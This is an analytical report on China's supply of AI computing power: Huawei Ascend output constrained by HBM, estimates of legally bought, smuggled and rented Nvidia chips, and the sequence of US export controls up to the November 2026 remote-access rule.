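| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
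| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Half of these chips have no HBM. Epoch thinks Huawei designed the 950PR to use something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for the first stage of answering a prompt, when the model processes the user's text and memory speed matters less. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models, but their calculation assumed a fixed chip design, which Huawei changed.

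The 910C row shows how fast Huawei is using up its stockpile of foreign HBM, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million. It calculates that Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of these, including those lost to failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs, and HBM smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000. Epoch's smuggling figures are much less certain than the rest because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

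### Epoch AI's projection

For later years, Epoch estimates how much computing power Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM. It starts with the number of wafers CXMT is likely to devote to HBM and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. After subtracting losses, it assumes Huawei gets 75% of the remaining memory in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It then adds a smaller amount from XMC, divides by the memory in each chip, and converts the chips to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch estimates Nvidia's production similarly, based on Nvidia's share of the world's HBM.

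The gap between the companies is Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM multiplied by its advantage in compute per gigabyte:

| | Usable HBM | Compute per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028, when it would make just under 1 million H100e. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM would raise the 2028 figure to 11%, but Epoch considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

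The 1% figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese but isn't HBM, so it doesn't measure China's whole domestic capacity. Epoch's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 950PRs, which come to about 380,000 H100e, and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM add about 120,000. Together they are a little over 2% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch expects from Nvidia that year, about four times the share that Chinese HBM alone would allow. Including chips with foreign memory, Huawei's total is 880,000 H100e, or just under 4% of Nvidia's.

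Epoch's projection uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers, so it is not an independent check on SemiAnalysis. If CXMT converts its factories to HBM much faster than expected, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Epoch's timing assumptions together cut its 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM by a factor of four. But ordinary errors don't close the gap between Nvidia and Huawei. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much as Huawei does with Chinese HBM.

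Huawei's share in 2028 is about 3% when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% when measured by arithmetic.

A comparison with Nvidia also hides how much Huawei's absolute output could grow. Epoch roughly estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, in an optimistic scenario where Chinese memory factories expand rapidly. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about as much as the whole world's stock when Epoch counted just over 15 million. A country content to do what the leader could do a few years earlier might then have enough chips.

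### Nearly 90% of a small market

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, gives a more optimistic picture of China's progress in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), forecasting that domestic suppliers would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. It credits improvements in Chinese production and packaging, along with government pressure to buy Chinese chips. This forecast and Epoch's can both be right, because TrendForce compares Chinese chips with the foreign chips that reach China, while Epoch compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output.

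If Chinese firms make 1 million H100e in a year and foreign firms sell 110,000 in China, the domestic share is 90%. If the US and Chinese governments then let in 500,000 of Nvidia's H200s, each counted as one H100e, the domestic share falls to 62%, even though Chinese factories have made as many chips as before and China has much more compute. This could happen, since TrendForce notes reports that Beijing might ease its own restrictions on the H200, though it thinks successful shipments remain highly uncertain.

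A high domestic share can therefore mean that local producers are good, that the government has kept competitors out, or both. It is still useful evidence about demand. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia chips have to get Huawei's working, and their complaints help Huawei improve its software. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre. Epoch expects Huawei to make twice that number in 2026.

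Huawei has also sped up its release schedule. In September 2025 it planned to release the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). A year later it moved the first version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027. Epoch's projection uses the older schedule, so it may underestimate the performance of Huawei's chips in 2027.

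The effect on total output is probably smaller than the new date suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the 960DT twice the 8-bit throughput of the 950DT and 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 144 in the full version of the 950DT. If memory limits production, Huawei can make half as many of the new chips from the same supply, each twice as fast, so total compute stays the same. Huawei acknowledged at the launch that it could not make enough chips to meet domestic demand.

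### What "indigenous" means for a chip

For forecasting, it is more useful to ask what would happen to Ascend production if a particular foreign supply suddenly stopped than to ask whether the chips are strictly indigenous. No Ascend chip meets a strict definition, because even one with Chinese dies and Chinese memory is made in factories that use many foreign machines. Few countries' chips would meet that definition.

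Huawei could make only a fixed number of chips from its stock of TSMC dies and Samsung stacks. By contrast, a lithography tool that SMIC already owns can keep producing dies for years if someone can maintain it. If Washington and its allies stopped all sales of new tools, SMIC's expansion would suffer long before its existing production did. The knowledge CXMT gained from the German company Qimonda is even more secure, because nobody can take back what CXMT's engineers have learned from Qimonda's documents and people.

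An analyst can count a part as indigenous if the country could keep making it through the forecast period without further foreign supplies. The answer can therefore change with the forecast date. SMIC's 7-nanometre dies might count as indigenous in a forecast for 2027 but not in one for 2035, if the imported machines used to make them wear out and China hasn't learned to replace them.

Huawei's worst shortage now is of HBM, but lithography will probably be harder to replace. CXMT already makes some HBM, and the planned increase from 5,000 to 100,000 wafers a month depends on money, yields and access to tools rather than on inventing a new kind of machine. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China has never received one, though CSIS's sources said that ASML was about to ship some in early 2020. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same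 layer several times to print finer patterns, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next generation of chips.

Huawei is working on its own EUV technology at research sites in Shanghai and Shenzhen. CSIS cites a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei is spending $1.66 billion on the Shanghai site. Epoch does not expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready until after 2030, although forecasts about a secret programme deserve a wide margin of error. In the meantime, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which is due to reach the Ascend line in 2030. Stacking requires machines that bond wafers with great precision. The leading makers of these machines are also European, but US export controls don't cover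 the machines, and Chinese firms have started to build their own.

Epoch's figures show lithography becoming the tighter limit. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory supply shrinks, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte more than triples. The compute advantage comes partly from packing more transistors into each chip, so more Chinese memory would not remove it.

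## Nvidia computing power that reached Chinese firms

Chinese developers have trained most of their notable models on foreign chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 22 notable models that came entirely from China and whose hardware is known. The developers used Chinese chips for only two of them.

A Chinese firm can buy a foreign chip legally, buy one from a smuggler, or rent time on one in another country. Analysts know the legal sales fairly well because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their revenue. They estimate smuggling from court cases and newspaper investigations. They know so little about rented chips that the upper bound of one estimate is 13 times the lower bound.

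### Legal purchases

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. When Washington tightened its rules in 2022 and 2023, Nvidia designed weaker chips that the new rules still allowed, so the products on sale kept changing:

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
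| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various dates | 36,000 | 22,000 |

Almost half of the total is H20s. The H20 does only about 15% as much arithmetic as an H200, but it has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 at running models. China therefore bought more capacity for running models than the total of 460,000 H100-equivalents suggests.

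In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to China under licence. Nearly a year later the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868, or about a quarter. These were H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. If each counts as one H100e, the approved chips amount to almost twice the computing power China had bought legally until then.

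Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had been cleared to buy the H200 by May 2026, but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The published records still list approved orders for Tencent, Alibaba and others as not shipped. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, Nvidia told Reuters that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

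A licence means only that the American government allows the sale. The seller still has to accept the conditions, the buyer has to want the chips, and the buyer's own government has to let them in. When Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume. Beijing has also imposed its own limits on the H200. Adding all 880,000 approved chips to China's stock would probably overstate deliveries many times over.

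### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), including its co-founder. The Californian company builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses the three of conspiring to send servers to China in breach of export law. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that Supermicro was not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators.

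Prosecutors say that a front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and was passing them on to China. They specifically allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Newspapers often quote $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, but that is the total the company bought. The true amount may still be well above $510 million because, according to the indictment, the company couldn't have stored or used so many servers, and brokers sent most of them to China.

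The alleged methods were simple, though none has yet been proven in court. GZERO Media describes shipments through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, dummy servers to fool American inspectors, and a hairdryer to loosen labels and serial numbers.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was founded in 2023 and joined Nvidia's partner programme that year. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips rests largely on the difference of about 50,000.

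Those processors may be in China, in a warehouse, in a data centre that Nvidia didn't visit, or with a buyer in another country. American officials began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American goods and will usually be refused. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* gives the official reason as a significant risk of diversion. Officials can list a firm because of a risk, without proving that it has broken any law.

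The Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed when the listing took effect, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the other listed firms belongs to Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and said the firm had never diverted restricted chips. Singapore is separately investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its server purchases.

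Megaspeed also legally rented much of its equipment to Alibaba. A Chinese customer could therefore have used processors in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres without any smuggling. If the missing 50,000 chips were abroad and rented out, they should be counted as rented. An analyst who adds separate estimates of smuggled and rented chips could easily count them twice.

### What Nvidia says

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, he remarked that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. That is a poor argument, since smugglers can use ordinary freight services. In August 2026 Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million, allegedly using forklifts and shipping containers.

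Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything or broken export law. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that he blamed diversion several buyers down the supply chain. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating.

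So Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. It has not offered its own estimate of how much.

### How Epoch AI estimates the amount

The most detailed public estimate is from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains outside China and the other on chips for sale inside China. Each is a range produced by repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain inputs and calculating the total.

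Epoch collected the chip diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, so about nine-tenths of the total comes from one untried indictment and one investigation without charges. One case for which Epoch can cite a plea deal, against Hao Global, involved 1,776 chips.

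Epoch then discounts these figures. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It subtracts roughly another 20% in case the reports are wrong.

The last step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has found. Epoch assumes that the public cases cover about 25% of the total, so it divides by that share. In simplified form:

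**smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate**

Using the midpoint of each range for Supermicro and Megaspeed, and counting the smaller cases in full, gives about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

This rough version gives 1.5 million if the detection rate is 10% and 190,000 if it is 80%, so changing that number alone reproduces nearly all of Epoch's interval. (Epoch's main text gives the detection rate as 10% to 80%, though a footnote has 10% to 60%.) Whether the missing Megaspeed chips reached China has a smaller but still large effect. The result falls to about 430,000 if none of them did and rises to almost 800,000 if all of them did.

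Epoch had little evidence for its 25% figure and drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It thought these crimes were a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use records to uncover earlier deals. Some chip cases fit this description, including one from Florida in which the Justice Department alleges a scheme that ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

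But large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. A $2.5 billion scheme involves more people, paperwork and inspections than a sale of 60 chips. Dividing the whole database by 25% assumes that three times as much went undetected as was detected, even among schemes as large as the Supermicro one. If investigators have already found most of the very large schemes and missed mainly small ones, Epoch's diversion estimate is too high. On the other hand, enforcement is weak. CNAS calculates that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice BIS's annual spending on export enforcement.

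Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers advertise them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found a similar number. To estimate how many chips are resold, Epoch follows CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. For 2025 it widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers, and allows for larger sellers during the months when Washington had banned the H20. It assumes that about 82% of chips pass through this market, and adds an allowance for those that firms bring in without a dealer.

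Taking roughly the middle values, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, gives a total of 120,000 chips for 2024, or about 146,000 with the allowance. A few very big dealers could make the true total far higher, but it couldn't be lower by as much, because sales can't fall below zero. Across both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch takes a weighted average of the two sets of simulated results, with more weight on the diversion results because those cases come with specific quantities. The median of the combined estimate is 660,000, which is closer to the resale figure despite the weights. This is because both distributions have a long upper tail, so a very high result from either method raises the average a lot.

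Averaging also narrows the interval. The blend's lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either method alone. The narrower interval would be justified if the two methods made unrelated errors, but both rely partly on the same reporting and include several of the same cases. The interval should probably be somewhat wider than the published one.

Epoch describes the 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total compute. That total includes legal imports, Chinese chips and smuggled chips, but not chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Adding a million rented H100e would reduce the smuggled share to less than a quarter.

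### CNAS, ChinaTalk and the customs records

CNAS's estimate covered only 2024 and had a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and front companies that set up as real cloud providers, buy in bulk and send part of the order to China. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers warned that this data was patchy and probably unreliable.

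ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and ran its own simulation for 2025. In H100e, the estimates compare as follows:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000, as Epoch AI converts it | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's estimate for 2025 is about 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54% higher in compute. The gap in compute is larger because Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumes fewer were. The B200, a Blackwell chip, does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100.

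These estimates agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. ChinaTalk starts from CNAS's number, and Epoch's resale model uses CNAS's assumptions about sellers. All of them are also highly sensitive to the latest scandal. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro charges became public, and then rose by 30%.

Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of research summaries, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion were all Nvidia servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, they would contain about 180,000 H100e. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, a gap this large in trade with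 one country makes an estimate of several hundred thousand H100e in total more believable.

The total is also a poor measure of what buyers can do with the chips. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one of the largest orders that journalists have traced to a single buyer was for 2,400. Nvidia won't repair smuggled equipment, though engineers elsewhere may be able to. Hundreds of thousands of chips scattered among many buyers can run a great many models and train moderately large ones, but they are much less useful for a frontier training run.

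### Rented chips

Renting had none of these problems, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. That is about 37,500 H100e, more than in any smuggling case in Epoch's database except Supermicro and Megaspeed. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

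King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set bounds on the total. To find the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100e that the main American chip designers sold between 2022 and 2025. She removed sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left about 16 million. She then subtracted the chips that leading American AI labs use, which left 11 million, and reduced this to 9 million after looking more closely at Nvidia's smaller customers.

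Her lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. That is about 18 times the size of Tencent's deal.

King thinks the real number is probably near the bottom of this range. The 9 million figure covers all the compute available to rent commercially, so it would be correct only if Chinese firms had rented all of it. ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up known or suspected clusters, including the largest, a ByteDance project with Oracle in Johor, and then applies a multiplier to account for unreported deals. That multiplier has the same weakness as Epoch's detection rate for smuggling.

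Cloud companies presumably know how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, but they don't publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served firms headquartered in China, and none would say. Until November 2026, American rules did not require overseas data centres to identify their users. Providers might not know they are serving a Chinese firm if their customer is a reseller or a subsidiary registered elsewhere. Carnegie reports that many Chinese customers reserve capacity for five to seven years. Some of these contracts are for unfinished data centres, so counting contracts gives a higher figure than counting working chips.

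A Chinese firm can train a whole model on rented chips at one large foreign site, as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have done. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use their rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays, but those delays only stop a firm from combining chips in several countries. An analyst therefore needs to know the size of the largest rented cluster as well as the total amount rented.

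### China's total, counted in two ways

ChinaTalk estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes 460,000 from legal purchases, 452,000 smuggled, about 1 million rented, and 904,000 from Chinese chips, most of them Huawei's. The estimate does not subtract worn-out chips. Foreign chips provide about two-thirds of the total, and many of the Huawei chips in the other third contain foreign parts.

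Other totals are smaller because they leave out some of the ways Chinese firms get computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled and rented chips from its figures for Chinese ownership. Epoch did not expect smuggling to supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to come close to the American cloud giants.

A day after its supply count, ChinaTalk published a second article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which started from demand. (It quotes the earlier total as 2.7 million.) Its author estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do, wherever the chips are, and then how many chips that work requires:

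1. Running models keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. If chips in service are busy 55% of the time, this takes about 431,000.
2. Training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters are active for four months a year at 80% utilisation, this takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
3. Many more chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. If only 20% of the whole fleet is operating at any moment, the fleet is 2.8 million.

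The two authors did not discuss their estimates until both were finished, and they were surprised by how closely the results agreed. But the demand method's result depends almost entirely on the 20% figure. At 30% the estimated fleet is 1.9 million, and at 10% it is 5.6 million, so the method would have seemed to confirm almost any plausible supply count.

The final step also appears to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 chips already include those that are idle overnight or between training runs, but the 20% is supposed to be the share of the fleet that is operating. The operating chips would be the 237,000 running models plus an average of about 34,000 training them, or about 271,000 in total. Dividing that by 20% gives a fleet of only about 1.4 million, which is less than the 1.8 million chips inside China in ChinaTalk's supply count, even before adding rented chips. The demand calculation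 therefore doesn't provide much support for the 2.8 million figure, which depends on guesses about smuggling and renting.

The best available figures for each foreign route are:

| Route | Quantity | Period | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | About 460,000 H100e (395,000 to 570,000) | 2020 to 2025 | Fairly high, as sellers report their revenue. Less certain for the A100. |
| H200 and MI325X licences | 879,868 chips approved, very few delivered | Approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 | High for approvals. Deliveries have no published count. |
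| Smuggling, public allegations only | About 282,000 H100e | 2024 and 2025 | Low. Mostly Supermicro and Megaspeed, with nothing yet proven in court against either. |
| Smuggling, estimated total | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million), Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Low. Depends on a guessed detection rate. |
| Renting abroad | 670,000 to 9 million H100e, King; about 1 million, ChinaTalk | Estimates from 2026 | Very low. Probably near the bottom of King's range. |

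## United States controls on chips and rented computing, 2022 to 2026

The United States has tried to close nearly every route by which Chinese firms get foreign computing power, usually after the firms had used that route for a year or more. Each rule is therefore good evidence of what officials expected China to do next. Their concerns shifted from open purchases and imported tools in 2022 to the identity of customers renting chips in Malaysia in 2026.

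### The rules in order

The controls of October 2022, which BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises, covered advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the tools that make them. BIS has said that it wanted to stop China from buying advanced chips and from making them. Officials therefore took both routes into account from the start, but they expected China to buy chips through ordinary shipments. One of the controls limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia stayed under this limit by slowing the links in the A800 and H800, which did as much arithmetic as the A100 and H100.

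In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with a test of *performance density*, roughly a chip's computing power divided by its area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), sellers of some chips below the new limit had to notify BIS before exporting them. BIS also restricted more chipmaking tools, and it extended its licence requirements to 43 countries because it now expected Chinese buyers to use middlemen. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, which had low computing power but ran models well.

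By December 2024 US officials were paying more attention to Chinese factories. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) explains that the new rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. The rules restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which Huawei could not finish its chips. They also made more use of the *foreign direct product rule*, which lets Washington require a licence for goods made abroad using American technology. Officials now assumed that China would make its own chips with imported memory and machines.

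Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was about foreign contract chipmakers, after TSMC had made dies that reached Huawei through intermediaries. Chipmakers had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they showed otherwise in one of several approved ways.

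The AI Diffusion Rule was based on the assumption that chips sold almost anywhere might end up serving China. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries: eighteen allies that could import without limit, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, which would normally be refused, and all the rest, which each had a default quota. The quota was 790 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave security commitments could get up to twice as much. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) adds that a single buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

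Quotas make sense if officials can't tell which shipments smugglers will divert, because a quota limits the total that can be diverted. But quotas restrict countries that don't divert chips as much as those that do, and several of America's partners objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

A month earlier, the government had told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. This made sense only if officials cared about China's capacity to run models as well as to train them. They lifted the restriction in July.

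Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that when BIS dropped the rule, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export law. BIS also told them to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre was training models for a Chinese company, because the work might have military uses. Officials therefore knew about rented compute 18 months before they required a general licence for it.

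From January 2026, BIS reviewed H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming denial. This reopened the legal import route that the first rule was written to close. The May 2026 guidance on chips shipped to Chinese-owned firms abroad still did not address rented computing.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on rented compute, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

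A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758**

National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would also exceed the limit. This limit is very low compared with a frontier training cluster and less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import each year without a licence.

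BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't get around the limit by splitting a large customer's computing among linked buildings. The operator could still rent 700 H100s to a Chinese firm at each of several unconnected sites. To collect 100,000 H100s that way, the firm would need 143 sites, and it couldn't use all the chips together for one training run.

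Exporters must also obtain records of how a data centre checks the customers who rent from it, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a violation.

The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. A Malaysian operator that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers needs permission before it rents 800 of them to a Chinese firm, even if the chips never leave Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the requirement also covers operators that had no part in importing the chips, and American-owned data centres abroad.

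Data centres that were already providing this much compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and has not published the factors it will consider.

The rule exempts data centres that serve covered companies only with commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest existing products and content. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese firm could therefore rent computing in Virginia, at least until BIS changes the rule.

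BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for local customers. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

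The first four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where much of the renting and smuggling has taken place. Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, cites a White House statement that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. He thinks the fifth country, Brazil, might have been included because of its large computing industry and weak rules on disclosing company ownership.

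BIS also removed some of the ways a foreign chipmaker could show that a Chinese customer's design was not a restricted AI chip. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its quotas and its control on model weights.

### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, but about a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s. The share is higher for training because the rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

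ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute falls behind by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. The amount stopped depends on what the rule covers, how many applications BIS approves and how much gets through anyway. In simplified form:

**share stopped = share covered × share refused a licence × share that doesn't leak**

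Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS refuses licences for 80% of that, and customers obtain 25% of the refused compute anyway. The rule then stops 57% of all rented compute, and the delay is about six months. If BIS interprets the recommender exemption so broadly that the rule covers only half of rented compute, the share stopped falls to 30% and the delay to a little over three months.

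The exemption could matter that much. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company. ChinaTalk thinks that company is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance has a real recommender business, and an inspector may find it hard to establish what a particular chip was used for on a given day.

About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three Johor data centres. If the sites Epoch doesn't track are similarly concentrated, BIS could cover most of the overseas compute linked to Chinese tenants by inspecting a few sites. ChinaTalk expects the delay in Chinese models' capabilities to be smaller than the delay in compute, because Chinese developers can learn from American models or steal them.

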